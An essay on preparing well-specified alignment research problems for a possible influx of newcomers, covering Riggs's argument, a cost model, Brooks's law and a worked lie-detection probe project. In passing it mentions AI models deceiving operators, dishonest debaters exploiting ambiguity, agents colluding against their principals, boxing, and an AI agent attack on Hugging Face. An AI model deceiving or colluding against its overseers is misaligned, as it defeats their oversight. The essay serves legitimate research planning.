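# Shovel-ready alignment research as preparation for an influx of researchers

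## What the strategy is and what it prepares for

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are hard to supervise. Engineers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behaviour directly, so a system can score well in training and still act in ways nobody wanted. Shovel-ready alignment research is a proposal to prepare research problems now in case the field suddenly grows. Its supporters expect that an AI accident, or an alignment failure too plain to dispute, could bring in many researchers within months who have never worked on alignment. These newcomers would waste much of their effort if they had nothing useful to start on. A problem is shovel-ready when its author has specified it well enough that a competent newcomer can start on it within days. American politicians popularised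 the phrase in 2009 to describe building projects that could absorb stimulus money at once.

Alignment already has a rough technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to five problems in an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Negative side effects are the damage a system does while pursuing its goal. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing harm, and robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in conditions unlike the training data. Scalable oversight means judging AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision and that people will not be able to reliably supervise a system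 that outperforms them.

Another large part of the field, interpretability, tries to make the inside of a model understandable. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to find which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, even the engineers who build a system can often follow its reasoning only by reading its "chain of thought", the text it writes to itself while it works. The investigators of the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, depended on such text. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would remove this source of information.

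### The argument from t'

Logan Riggs set out the case for preparing in *Frame for Take-Off Speeds to inform compute governance & scaling alignment*, posted on 13 May 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. He imagines a future moment, t', when something leads the world to put far more resources into alignment. The trigger might be a terrible accident, a documented failure such as a model partly deceiving its operators, or AI coming to make up most of GDP. Riggs thinks that over 90% of all the resources ever spent on alignment could be spent between t' and either a catastrophe or a "pivotal act", the field's term for one action decisive enough to remove the danger.

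For the 90% to hold, the effort after t' has to exceed nine times the effort before it. A large influx could achieve this because the field started small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers at the time. If 300 people had worked for five years before t', they would have put in 1,500 researcher-years, and 10,000 newcomers would put in nine times as much in about sixteen months. For comparison, more than 10,000 people went to NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, in 2019. But the share depends heavily on how long the period after t' lasts. If the end comes three months after the accident, the same 10,000 people contribute 2,500 researcher-years, or roughly 60% of the total, and they spend most of that time learning the subject. Riggs offers the 90% figure only as a possibility and gives no data for it.

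Riggs argues that limits on the computing power available to AI developers could backfire if chips and software keep improving in the meantime. The limits might delay t' without delaying the dangerous systems, which would shorten the period of large effort. For the same reason, he sees value in bringing t' forward. If a clear demonstration of deception in a model would persuade machine-learning researchers to switch fields, producing it sooner would mean more total work on alignment. He suggests asking those researchers which capability, good or bad, would make them seriously consider switching.

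His causes of t' differ in how much time they leave to prepare, which he doesn't discuss. AI's share of the economy would presumably rise over years, and universities and companies could expand their training as it rose. After an accident, people would arrive without warning and faster than anyone could teach them, and shovel-ready work is mostly preparation for that case.

### Why more researchers may not mean more progress

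Riggs qualifies his argument with a warning that most AI researchers who try alignment will probably either do work of little impact or repeat existing work. He again offers no data for this guess, but there are reasons to take it seriously. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, another 2022 essay, says machine-learning researchers are used to success they can measure easily and research directions that split into parts. Alignment lacked easy measures of success, and its problems did not break down cleanly into pieces that people could work on in isolation. It also had no established paradigm, meaning no shared account of what the problems are and what would count as solving them.

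The essay still favours adding more people. Even when no one has a clear direction, more researchers raise the odds that someone finds something useful, and some work can be divided among them. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, much of the labour is understanding individual circuits (small groups of a network's components that together perform one function). The essay considers this fairly low-skill work that many people can do in parallel, limited more by total hours of labour than by top researchers' time.

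The essay also estimates that total alignment progress might double or triple if a significant fraction of AI researchers made progress on alignment at 5% of a specialist's rate. It assumes 49 units of other AI research for every unit of safety research. Twenty newcomers at 5% equal one specialist, so if the same ratio holds for people, doubling progress would take about two-fifths of all other AI researchers, and tripling it would take about four-fifths. No accident short of a calamity would move that many people into alignment. A smaller influx would have to work at much more than 5% of a specialist's rate to make a comparable difference, and preparation is meant to raise that percentage.

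One of the three remedies Riggs proposes is to write documents that record known dead ends, so that people don't repeat old failures. He would model them on a page about "boxed" AI. Boxing means confining a powerful system so that it can affect the world only through a few narrow channels. A proposed box must be airtight and still leave the system useful enough, through those channels, to carry out a pivotal act. A newcomer who reads the page can see within minutes whether a new design meets both requirements.

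In a companion post published the same day, *Alignment as Constraints* (2022), Riggs turns this into a procedure. He would write down the constraints that work in an area ought to satisfy, which for interpretability might include revealing possible deception or showing which goal a model is pursuing. He would then put the argument to the people doing that research at Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI, revise it after their replies, repeat the process, and publish the result. He expects that they will change direction, he will change his mind, or both sides will find the point they disagree on and can bet on it. He thinks the method would also suit neighbouring fields, since a researcher on bias and fairness may accept an extra constraint more readily than a change of field. He concedes that constraints are mostly useful for knowing what to avoid. His only suggestion for finding new directions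 is to break existing proposals into components and recombine them, and he expects most of the combinations to be trash.

The next remedy, specifying sub-problems clearly, is the core of the shovel-ready idea. Riggs considers this really hard and suggests grounding the problems in formalisms that other fields already use. If it worked, outsiders could make visible progress, and funders could pay researchers with no interest in alignment to work on the problems today, through bounties or something like the Millennium Prizes in mathematics.

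Levine's survey, written for mathematicians with no experience in AI safety, contains a good example of a shovel-ready problem. Two programs read each other's source code before each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each program, called a "FairBot", searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots do cooperate, even though the arrangement seems circular. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Here P is "both FairBots cooperate". A program that has to stop can search only proofs up to some length, and the open problem is to find what length is enough for the FairBots to cooperate. The general question is how many symbols the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might need if its hypothesis has a proof of k symbols.

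Levine then suggests first implementing a bounded proof search for two given programs in a weak logical system and tabulating the smallest length limit at which they cooperate. A logician who can program could start on that within days, so the problem passes the test. It is much harder to tell whether the answer would make any deployed system safer. Levine points out that agents able to read one another might also collude against the people they work for.

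The last remedy is infrastructure that scales, which Riggs describes only vaguely. He mentions courses, workshops and reading that could steer newcomers away from wasted effort, but doesn't settle who would provide them. His one practical suggestion is that whatever would serve 10,000 people should ideally also serve the thousand or so who, in his estimate, already wanted to do alignment research in 2022. This means the strategy can be tested without a disaster. If a course or a problem list doesn't help the people arriving now, there is little reason to expect it to help a much larger group.

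### Who would arrive, and what each group lacks

Newcomers have very different gaps in their expertise. Levine divides building an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. Machine-learning researchers tend to concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment, while the definitions and measures depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others.

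Machine-learning researchers can run experiments from their first day, but they lack a sense of which experiments bear on alignment and which ideas have already failed. Some may also not be committed to reducing risk from AI. A commenter on Ryan's list of field-building projects, from the San Francisco Bay Area research-training programme MATS, worries that programmes that do not select for that commitment could end up training talent for ordinary AI development.

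Engineers whom a company moves onto safety work after an incident would have access to the company's own models and code, which most outsiders never get. They would probably be weakest at the early stages in Levine's scheme, deciding what to require of a system and how to measure it. They could also be the quickest to arrive and the quickest to leave, because a manager can reassign them in an afternoon.

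Academics from other fields bring methods that alignment may be short of. *Reshaping the AI Industry* reports interpretability researcher Chris Olah's suggestion that neuroscientists could move into mechanistic interpretability without much retraining, and Ryan wanted an organisation to recruit and onboard cybersecurity researchers. These people often lack practice with large models, and some may have too much faith in what they already know. A reader of Akash's post *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into* remarked that alignment experts tend to picture every newcomer as someone in their early twenties with no expertise. The reader thought newcomers with established careers may avoid several beginner's mistakes but wrongly believe that all would be well if only "these alignment kids" understood the newcomers' pet field.

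Students have time and few habits to unlearn, but they need technical training as well as an introduction to alignment. A well-specified problem therefore helps them less than other new researchers, unless someone also teaches them.

### What can be ready in advance

The strategy is to prepare four things for new researchers. An open-problem list is a published set of unsolved research questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare methods and gives machine-learning people the measurable success they are used to. Working code saves newcomers the months of building that come before a first experiment. It can include model organisms, which are AI models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a fault so that others can test ways of finding or fixing it. Recommended directions are an experienced person's judgement about which problems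 deserve attention first. All four are meant to shorten ramp-up time, the months between a researcher's arrival and their first useful contribution. None of them replaces a research lead, an experienced researcher who chooses directions and supervises others, and research leads are scarce. All four can also go out of date, since a prepared problem may be solved or irrelevant by the time the new researchers arrive.

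The value of this preparation depends first on whether people would come. According to *Reshaping the AI Industry*, most researchers and managers in AI had already heard the case for worrying and dismissed it. An accident might persuade them, but one reader of Riggs's post doubted this and asked whether COVID-19, an obvious biological disaster, had brought much money or competence into preventing the next pandemic. Preparation could affect whether people come a little. The essay speculates that making entry 10% easier might double the number of entrants.

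The researchers who arrive may not use what others have prepared. Established researchers can ignore a list of problems and follow their own ideas, and publishing a problem doesn't ensure that the right person sees it. Ryan called for more research contests and wanted them to have, among other things, a clear measure of success, a carefully chosen target audience and a plan for where the winners go next.

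*The field of AI alignment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accuses the field of "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. It argues that as the field grows, its researchers drift towards problems on which progress is easy. A commenter on the post noted that funders can hardly tell whom to support if good work stays hard to recognise for years. Shovel-ready research is especially exposed to the charge of streetlighting. Problems that can be specified well enough for a stranger to start on within days are usually ones the field already understands fairly well, and these may not include the problems that decide whether advanced AI is safe.

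## A simple calculation of what preparation is worth

Preparing problems for newcomers takes time that experienced people could spend doing alignment research themselves. A small model can illustrate when preparation is a better use of their time, though all its numbers are assumptions.

useful researcher-months = min(N, kM) × (T − r) × u

N newcomers arrive, and M research leads can each supervise k of them. The number who get supervision is the smaller of N and kM, and only their work counts here. Each has T months available and takes r months to ramp up, which leaves T − r productive months. A share u of that time goes into work that is neither a dead end nor a repeat of what others have done.

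Suppose an accident brings in 1,000 newcomers, the field has 60 research leads, and there are 12 months to work in. With no preparation, each lead can supervise five people, newcomers take six months to become useful, and 30% of their work after that counts. That gives 540 person-months of useful work (300 people × 6 months × 30%). With good preparation, each lead can supervise ten people, newcomers take three months to become useful, and 50% of their work counts. That gives 2,700 person-months (600 people × 9 months × 50%), a gain of 2,160.

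| Scenario | Supervised newcomers | Productive months each | Useful share | Useful months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 300 | 6 | 0.3 | 540 |
| Shorter ramp-up only | 300 | 9 | 0.3 | 810 |
| Less wasted work only | 300 | 6 | 0.5 | 900 |
| More newcomers per lead only | 600 | 6 | 0.3 | 1,080 |
| All three | 600 | 9 | 0.5 | 2,700 |

Supervision matters most, since doubling k doubles the total. The gains from making each of the three improvements alone sum to only 1,170 months. The other 990 months come from the improvements multiplying each other, so a project that makes just one of them gets much less than the full gain.

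Once the leads are supervising as many people as they can, extra arrivals add nothing. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 newcomers contribute nothing without preparation, compared with 400 with it. If 10,000 people came, the totals would still be 540 without preparation and 2,700 with it. If only 200 came, all of them would get supervision either way, and preparation would raise the total from 360 to 900.

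Assuming that unsupervised people do no useful work is probably too harsh. In the preliminary study *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (2013), developers with mentors were roughly three times as active as those without. If unsupervised newcomers did a third as much useful work as supervised ones, the totals for 1,000 arrivals would be 960 and 3,300, and further arrivals would add something. But activity isn't the same as useful work, and people without guidance are presumably also the most likely to repeat old mistakes.

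The advantage of preparation also depends on the time available. With six months, the unprepared field produces nothing, because the newcomers finish ramping up just as time runs out, while the prepared field gets 900 useful months. With two years, the unprepared field gets 1,620 and the prepared field gets 6,300, so the advantage shrinks from fivefold to just under fourfold.

### How plausible the inputs are

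Software teams offer some evidence on ramp-up time. The developers interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), both experienced and inexperienced, felt that it had taken them two to six months to settle into a new team. Learning to do research in an unfamiliar field could easily take longer.

Preparation seems to help. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers, where managers gave new hires a trivial first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The new hires reached their first pull request 30% sooner and made 23% more pull requests over their first twelve months than a control group. Interviews suggested that the task was useful because it made people set up their tools and learn how the team worked. An AI tool that automated the set-up and the search for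 documentation cut the time to a first pull request by 65%.

Going from six months to three is a 50% cut, which falls between those two results. But both results are a company's internal figures, and the paper only sketches the methods. A first pull request is also much easier to reach than a first useful research result. Working code can spare a newcomer the set-up, but learning which experiments are worth running takes longer, and newcomers don't learn it from a trivial first task.

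Doubling the number of people each lead can supervise is the boldest assumption, because a problem list doesn't give leads more time. *Please Turn Your Cameras On* (2020), on remote hiring during the pandemic, recommends a simple first task and current documentation, but also a technical mentor who stays with the new hire long enough to answer detailed questions. Mentoring takes time, and senior developers have said it affects their own productivity, according to *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of earlier research.

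The useful share u is a guess, and preparation could lower it. If the streetlighting complaint in *The field of AI alignment* is right, a popular list might send hundreds of people to problems that are easy to work on but don't matter. With 600 supervised newcomers and nine productive months each, the prepared total falls back to 540 if only 10% of the work is useful, which would cancel the gains from faster ramp-up and wider supervision.

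### Brooks's law

The formula ignores the time newcomers take from people who are already working. Fred Brooks made this problem famous in his 1975 book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*. His law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admits is an outrageous oversimplification.

Brooks divides the added work into training and communication. Every new worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so training grows in proportion to the number of workers. Communication can grow much faster. If each worker has to coordinate separately with every other worker, n workers have n(n−1)/2 links between them. Two workers have one link, three have three, and four have six.

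Brooks's worked example is a job that three people should finish in four months. The first quarter takes two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them. During that month only two people do the planned work, so seven person-months remain for five people with one month left. Dividing the job again also wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concludes that the project is as late as if nobody had been added.

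The same thing could happen after an influx into alignment. Suppose that, with preparation, each lead spends half their time supervising ten newcomers. Over a year, the 60 leads give up 360 months of their own research and get 2,700 useful months from newcomers. Within that year, the exchange is worthwhile only if a lead-month is worth less than 7.5 useful newcomer-months. Without preparation, if each lead spends a quarter of their time supervising five newcomers, the leads give up 180 months and get 540, so a lead-month must be worth less than three useful newcomer-months. The trained newcomers would still be there in later years, but people usually argue for an influx because there may not be many later years.

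Later studies have mostly tested a weaker claim, that people in larger teams produce less each. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined 201 open-source projects on GitHub, with teams of between 2 and 1,711 people. It estimated that doubling a team lowers average output per member by 22% to 30%, if the pattern of who edits whose code stays the same. Total output would still rise by 40% to 56%. If that rate held from 60 people to 660, eleven times the people would produce about three to five times as much. These diminishing returns are much milder than the effect Brooks's law describes. However, the study compares teams of different sizes and doesn't look at what happens in the months after someone adds people to a late project.

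Two research teams at ETH Zurich reached opposite conclusions from similar data. One reported that output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 projects, while the other found that it grew more slowly in all 58 of its projects. Most of the first team's projects had fewer than 50 contributors, and the second team chose only larger ones, but Gut and Goldman (2024) re-ran both analyses in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* and concluded that differences in measurement explained more of the disagreement than project size did. For instance, the first team seems to have discarded every result that missed a strict threshold for statistical significance, which removed the slopes close to zero.

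*Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main analysis by Gote and colleagues with four different tools for extracting the data. Larger teams had lower output per person with all four, although some of the underlying correlations varied a lot. So the direction looks fairly reliable, but the 22% to 30% is only a rough estimate.

Brooks writes that his law doesn't apply when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat, because people and months are then interchangeable. Some alignment work, such as studying separate circuits in a neural network, may be closer to reaping wheat than to building an operating system.

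A good problem list divides the work in advance. If 60 leads and 600 newcomers all had to coordinate with one another, there would be 217,470 links. If each lead and ten newcomers formed a separate group, and only the leads talked across groups, there would be 5,070. The GitHub evidence gives this arrangement some support, since Gote and colleagues found that teams whose members more often edited other people's code were less productive.

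Brooks points out that the number of independent subtasks limits how many people can work on a project, but the formula doesn't include this limit. If a list contains 100 independent problems and each can occupy three people, it has room for 300 newcomers. Even if the leads could supervise 600, the total would fall from 2,700 to 1,350. Splitting one problem into ten closely connected pieces wouldn't help, because the people working on them would have to keep talking to each other.

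### What remains when the newcomers arrive

The calculation so far assumes that the preparation is still up to date on the day of the accident. Suppose instead that half of the remaining problems lose relevance every two years, and that the influx comes three years after the leads prepare them. About 35% of the problems would still be relevant (0.5 to the power of 1.5). If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the gain falls from 2,160 useful months to about 764. Real lists may become outdated faster or slower, and code may become outdated at a different rate from problems.

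The influx may also never come. If the chance that it does is 30%, the expected gain is about 229 useful newcomer-months. If preparing takes two weeks from each of the 60 leads, or 30 lead-months in total, it is worthwhile as long as a month of a lead's own research is worth less than about 7.6 useful newcomer-months.

A lead-month may well be worth more. If newcomers work at 5% of a specialist's rate, a hypothetical figure from *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a lead-month is worth 20 newcomer-months. If the 5% already allows for half the newcomers' work being wasted, a lead-month is worth ten useful newcomer-months. In both cases, the preparation takes more time than it is worth. To break even, the chance of an influx would have to be about 79% in the first case or 39% in the second.

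Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the influx came after one year instead of three, about 71% of the problems would remain, and the break-even value of a lead-month would roughly double to 15.

### Preparing or doing the research now

The calculation slightly undervalues preparation, because it assumes that the prepared problems lose value over time while the leads' own research keeps its full value. In an essay on when to work on existential risks, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that early research can lose value too, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Distant dangers are harder to make out, so early work may address the wrong risk, or others may do the same work later with better tools. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research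 done later. If the leads' own research lost value at the same rate as the prepared problems, preparing would be worthwhile as long as a lead-month was worth no more than about 21.6 newcomer-months, so it would narrowly pass even at twenty to one.

Ord sees a stronger case for early work that changes the direction of a field, improves people's skills or brings in more people. He suggests that an hour spent on growth could plausibly be worth ten times as much as an hour spent on other work. Shovel-ready preparation gets its value from helping the field grow, but the problems themselves are specific and become outdated like any other early research. Teaching people to supervise would probably keep its value longer than a list of experiments on current models, because it doesn't depend on which problem turns out to matter.

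He gives other reasons to start some research early. Some results depend on earlier ones, and adding people can't speed up that sequence. Early results may also make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics. When he wrote, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which he took to mean that 25 to 35 years remained. About a decade has passed since then, and nearsightedness should matter less as the danger gets closer.

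Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, earlier work is better, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each additional month of work is worth more. This favours direct research over preparing for an influx. If powerful AI arrives before the influx, the leads' own results will still be useful, but a list that nobody has used will be worth very little.

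Direct research is therefore the better choice when an influx is unlikely or would be small, when problems become outdated quickly, when there are too few leads to supervise the newcomers, or when the leads are close to a result that only they could reach. In practice the choice is less stark than in the formula, because a lead who finishes a project can spend a week cleaning up the code and writing down the open questions.

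The calculation also leaves out everyone who enters the field without a crisis. If 100 people a year do so, and all of them already find supervisors, fresh problems and tools would raise each person's useful months in the first year from 1.8 to 4.5. Over three years, allowing for the same ageing, this would add about 500 useful months, more than twice the 229 expected from the influx. With both gains counted, the preparation would be justified as long as a lead-month is worth no more than about 24 newcomer-months. People who use a list every year would also notice when a problem on it had been solved, which nobody would do with a list kept only for an emergency.

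## What makes a problem ready for a newcomer

A problem list saves newcomers time only if they can start on an entry without asking its author what it meant. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), thinks alignment problems are often not stated that clearly. In an October 2025 talk, written up by Edmund Lau as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving said that researchers from mature disciplines can find the field frustrating because its core concepts are fuzzy and its definitions unfinished. He wanted people to write problems down clearly, in the language of each discipline that might help.

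A fully prepared problem has nine parts: the question, the reason it matters, the prior work, a first experiment, the materials, a success criterion, the expected time, the difficulty, and what a negative result would show.

### What goes wrong without each part

A newcomer needs a question specific enough to show them what to measure, such as "Do lie detectors that work on a small model still work on a larger one?" A broad question like "How can we make AI systems honest?" gives them a subject to read about, but they have to narrow it themselves, which takes more experience than almost anything else in research.

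Knowing why a problem matters helps a newcomer make the many small choices that no author can foresee. For example, UK AISI wants methods for "eliciting bad contexts", meaning inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a page of its research agenda, explains that such inputs could go into training data that resembles real use, so that good behaviour in training carries over. A researcher who doesn't know this might spend months collecting strings of gibberish that set the model off, though real use rarely looks like that.

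People can learn from prior work which failures to expect. In the oversight method called debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a less expert judge can work out which is right. According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, dishonest debaters in early OpenAI trials with humans could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. The researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments haven't used it. Someone who started a debate study without knowing this history might rediscover the problem and miss the obvious next experiment, which is to test cross-examination.

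The first experiment should be small and have a fairly predictable outcome, so reproducing a published result is often a good choice. Running it gets the tools working, much as a trivial first code change did for new hires at Microsoft. There are always more papers to read, and people tend to keep reading them if they have no first experiment to run.

The materials for a research problem include models, data, code, computing power and sometimes human participants. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists criteria for a network that many researchers could study in common, as biologists study fruit flies. It should be open source, cheap, easy to use and representative of other systems. Others should be able to repeat its training, and several copies should be available, each trained from a different random starting point. The networks researchers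 have mostly used so far meet only some of these criteria. When materials are missing, a project starts with months of engineering. For example, UK AISI wants studies of how well people can audit suspicious work by AI systems, but says researchers may have to build some of the test settings from scratch.

Without a success criterion, researchers can mistake a plausible story for a result. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in the model's internal activity and tried to say what the direction represented. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments with a much clearer test, so anyone with a new oversight method can see what it has to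 beat. Judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The baseline was "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debate did significantly better than consultancy, though only on this kind of task.

A failed experiment is informative only if the researcher can tell why it failed. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features for people to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a model's general training text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data did. Someone who had tried only the general text could easily have concluded that the model had no such feature, when the problem was the autoencoder's training data. The description of a ready problem should therefore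 list the mundane explanations for failure and how to rule them out. Irving argues that evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would be valuable for policy and deployment decisions, but a failure that might be due to a bug isn't such evidence.

Estimates of time and difficulty help people choose a problem and know when to stop. A newcomer five months into a project meant to take two should probably ask for help or drop it, but can't tell they are late without an estimate. The difficulty estimate should include the skills a problem needs, because in a list of one-line questions, a problem for a complexity theorist can look much like one for anybody who can program.

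### How existing formats compare

UK AISI published its agenda in 2025 for the Alignment Project, a research fund it runs with partners. The agenda, *Our priority research areas*, arranges the questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so an economist or a cryptographer can go straight to the relevant part. A typical entry has a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters, a list of subproblems and some reading. Many entries also separate established subproblems from questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work, which is very useful to a newcomer.

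The subproblems vary greatly in size. One is to measure how well "prover-estimator debate", a new version of debate, works with human participants. Another is to find out whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that an advanced AI system would have to use to deceive anyone. UK AISI's alignment team said that many problems in its own research agenda, published the same year, were "not concrete enough to work on yet". It still thought that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists, and that most were independent of one another. If so, the supply of supervisors would limit an influx of theorists more than the supply of separate problems would.

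Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists problems that individual members of the AI company's Alignment Science team thought important. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and offers no research support with it. Its strength is that it starts from what AI developers would find useful for making future systems safe, which is hard for outsiders to guess. Most entries open with a plain question, and some come close to describing a first experiment. One idea is to build a set of models with similar abilities but different personas and compare how they behave. Another is to test how much a model fine-tuned on easy maths problems improves on hard ones.

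The survey by Sharkey and colleagues presents the weaknesses of current methods as open problems. For example, when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model did only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Outsiders can't repeat this test on GPT-4, but the survey also reports performance losses of 10% to 40% in similar tests on GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary laptop. Although the survey doesn't say so, a newcomer could start by reproducing those losses and then try to reduce them.

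Grantmakers and researchers also circulate short proposals that explain a project, why it matters and what its first few months would involve. Lawrence, then a researcher on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, wrote nine similar proposals, noting who should take on each project, how to begin and what the core uncertainties were. Many such proposals describe an organisation to found or a programme to run, so whoever takes one on spends the first months on interviews and hiring.

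The scores below are rough judgements of a typical entry. A 2 means that entries usually include the part, a 1 that they include it sometimes or incompletely, and a 0 that they almost never include it.

| Part | UK AISI | Anthropic | Sharkey and colleagues | Short proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reason it matters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prior work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First experiment or step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
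| Materials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success criterion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meaning of a negative result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 18 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The totals are too close to rank the formats, and another reader could easily score several rows a point higher or lower. The formats' omissions are more informative than their totals. All four explain why a problem matters, but the three research documents don't estimate how long it would take, presumably because nobody has tried. Even a format that combined the best score from every row would total only 13.

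Filling the gaps takes experience. Lawrence thought that many newcomers wrote research agendas on subjects they didn't know well enough, and that they first needed to complete at least roughly one project worthy of a conference paper and an academic review of a related area. This suggests that the work falls to research leads, whose time is already the scarcest resource.

### From a broad question to a Monday morning

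UK AISI asks two questions that no newcomer could start on: "Can we determine when AI systems are lying to us?" and how anyone could argue that techniques developed on current models will work on future ones.

One of the institute's own subproblems is the narrower question of whether lie detection techniques scale well from weaker to more capable models. The drawback of narrowing the problem this way is that a trend across existing models is some evidence about future ones, but it could break if future models reason differently. A newcomer would still have to decide which technique to test, which models to test it on, and what counts as a lie.

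The next stage specifies the technique and defines a lie. The technique is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal activations to score how likely the model is to be lying. A lie can be defined as a false answer that the model gives on instruction to a question it otherwise answers correctly. In each conversation, the researcher would tell the model to lie about one topic and be honest about the rest. The topic would change between conversations so that the probe can't identify lies from the instruction alone. In a separate control, the user openly asks for a wrong answer to put in a quiz. If the probe flags those answers too, it is probably detecting falsehood rather than deception.

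This stage leaves out the most because it excludes half-truths, omissions and any lie a model tells for its own reasons, which is the kind of lie that worries people. Anthropic warns that monitors trained on artificial examples may not work on the dangerous outputs a model actually produces.

In the third stage, the newcomer chooses the models, say four sizes from one family with public weights, from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. Size now stands in for capability, and even the largest model is far behind the best commercial systems. The newcomer should also keep only the questions that all four models can answer, because otherwise a small model's ignorance would look like dishonesty. This excludes questions that only the strongest model can answer, which are the main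 cases where overseers need lie detectors. The experiment can still test whether probes get worse as models grow, but it can't show that probes are needed, because an ordinary fact-checker would catch most lies about the remaining questions.

The last stage decides how to score the probe. The newcomer trains it on some topics, tests it on others, and sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. The score is the share of lies it catches. With 1,000 honest answers, the threshold depends on ten false alarms, but with 100 it would depend on only one. With 500 lies per model and about 80% of them caught, two models' scores could differ by roughly five percentage points by chance, so a fall of ten points or more from the smallest model to the largest is a reasonable sign that the probe scales badly. The test is unrealistic about scale, because at a 1% rate a system that gives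 a million honest answers a day would set off 10,000 false alarms.

| Part | What the newcomer gets |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a linear probe catch a smaller share of lies as the models in one family get larger? |
| Reason it matters | Overseers will need detectors that keep working on models stronger than the ones they tested. |
| Prior work | The papers on linear probes by Goldowsky-Dill, Marks and Azaria that UK AISI recommends |
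| First experiment | On Monday, ask the smallest model 200 factual questions with and without the instruction to lie, and count how often it lies as told. |
| Materials | Four open models, a public set of factual questions, one 80-gigabyte graphics card and a script that saves activations |
| Success criterion | A clear answer either way: a fall of ten points or more means the probe scales badly, under five means no detectable fall, and anything between calls for more data. |
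| Expected time | About two months, which is a guess until someone has tried |
| Difficulty | Suitable for someone who can program and has trained a simple classifier; no alignment background needed |
| Negative result | If the probe fails on every model, check the labels, the choice of layer and the code first. A probe trained on shuffled labels should catch only about 1% of lies. |

If the probe gets worse on larger models even with obedient lies about simple facts, that is a real warning, but if it doesn't, the result offers little reassurance because the test leaves out most of what makes lying dangerous. Irving recommends stating what each formalisation captures and what it misses, so the entry should also list what this test leaves out. These omissions also suggest follow-up projects, such as repeating the test on a model organism trained to hide something. Anthropic's *Alignment Science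 Blog* announces an open-source replication of such a model organism.

### Whether concreteness selects the wrong problems

Each stage of the rewriting replaced something important with something easier to measure, so the charge of streetlighting applies to it too. According to UK AISI, researchers concentrate on problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable, and neglect others, because they struggle to identify the most critical ones. Lawrence says a key reason for mechanistic interpretability's popularity is that it has plenty of concrete project ideas and introductory material. That was meant as praise, but it also supports the objection, because if people go wherever someone has written the problems down, a subject's popularity is weak evidence of its importance.

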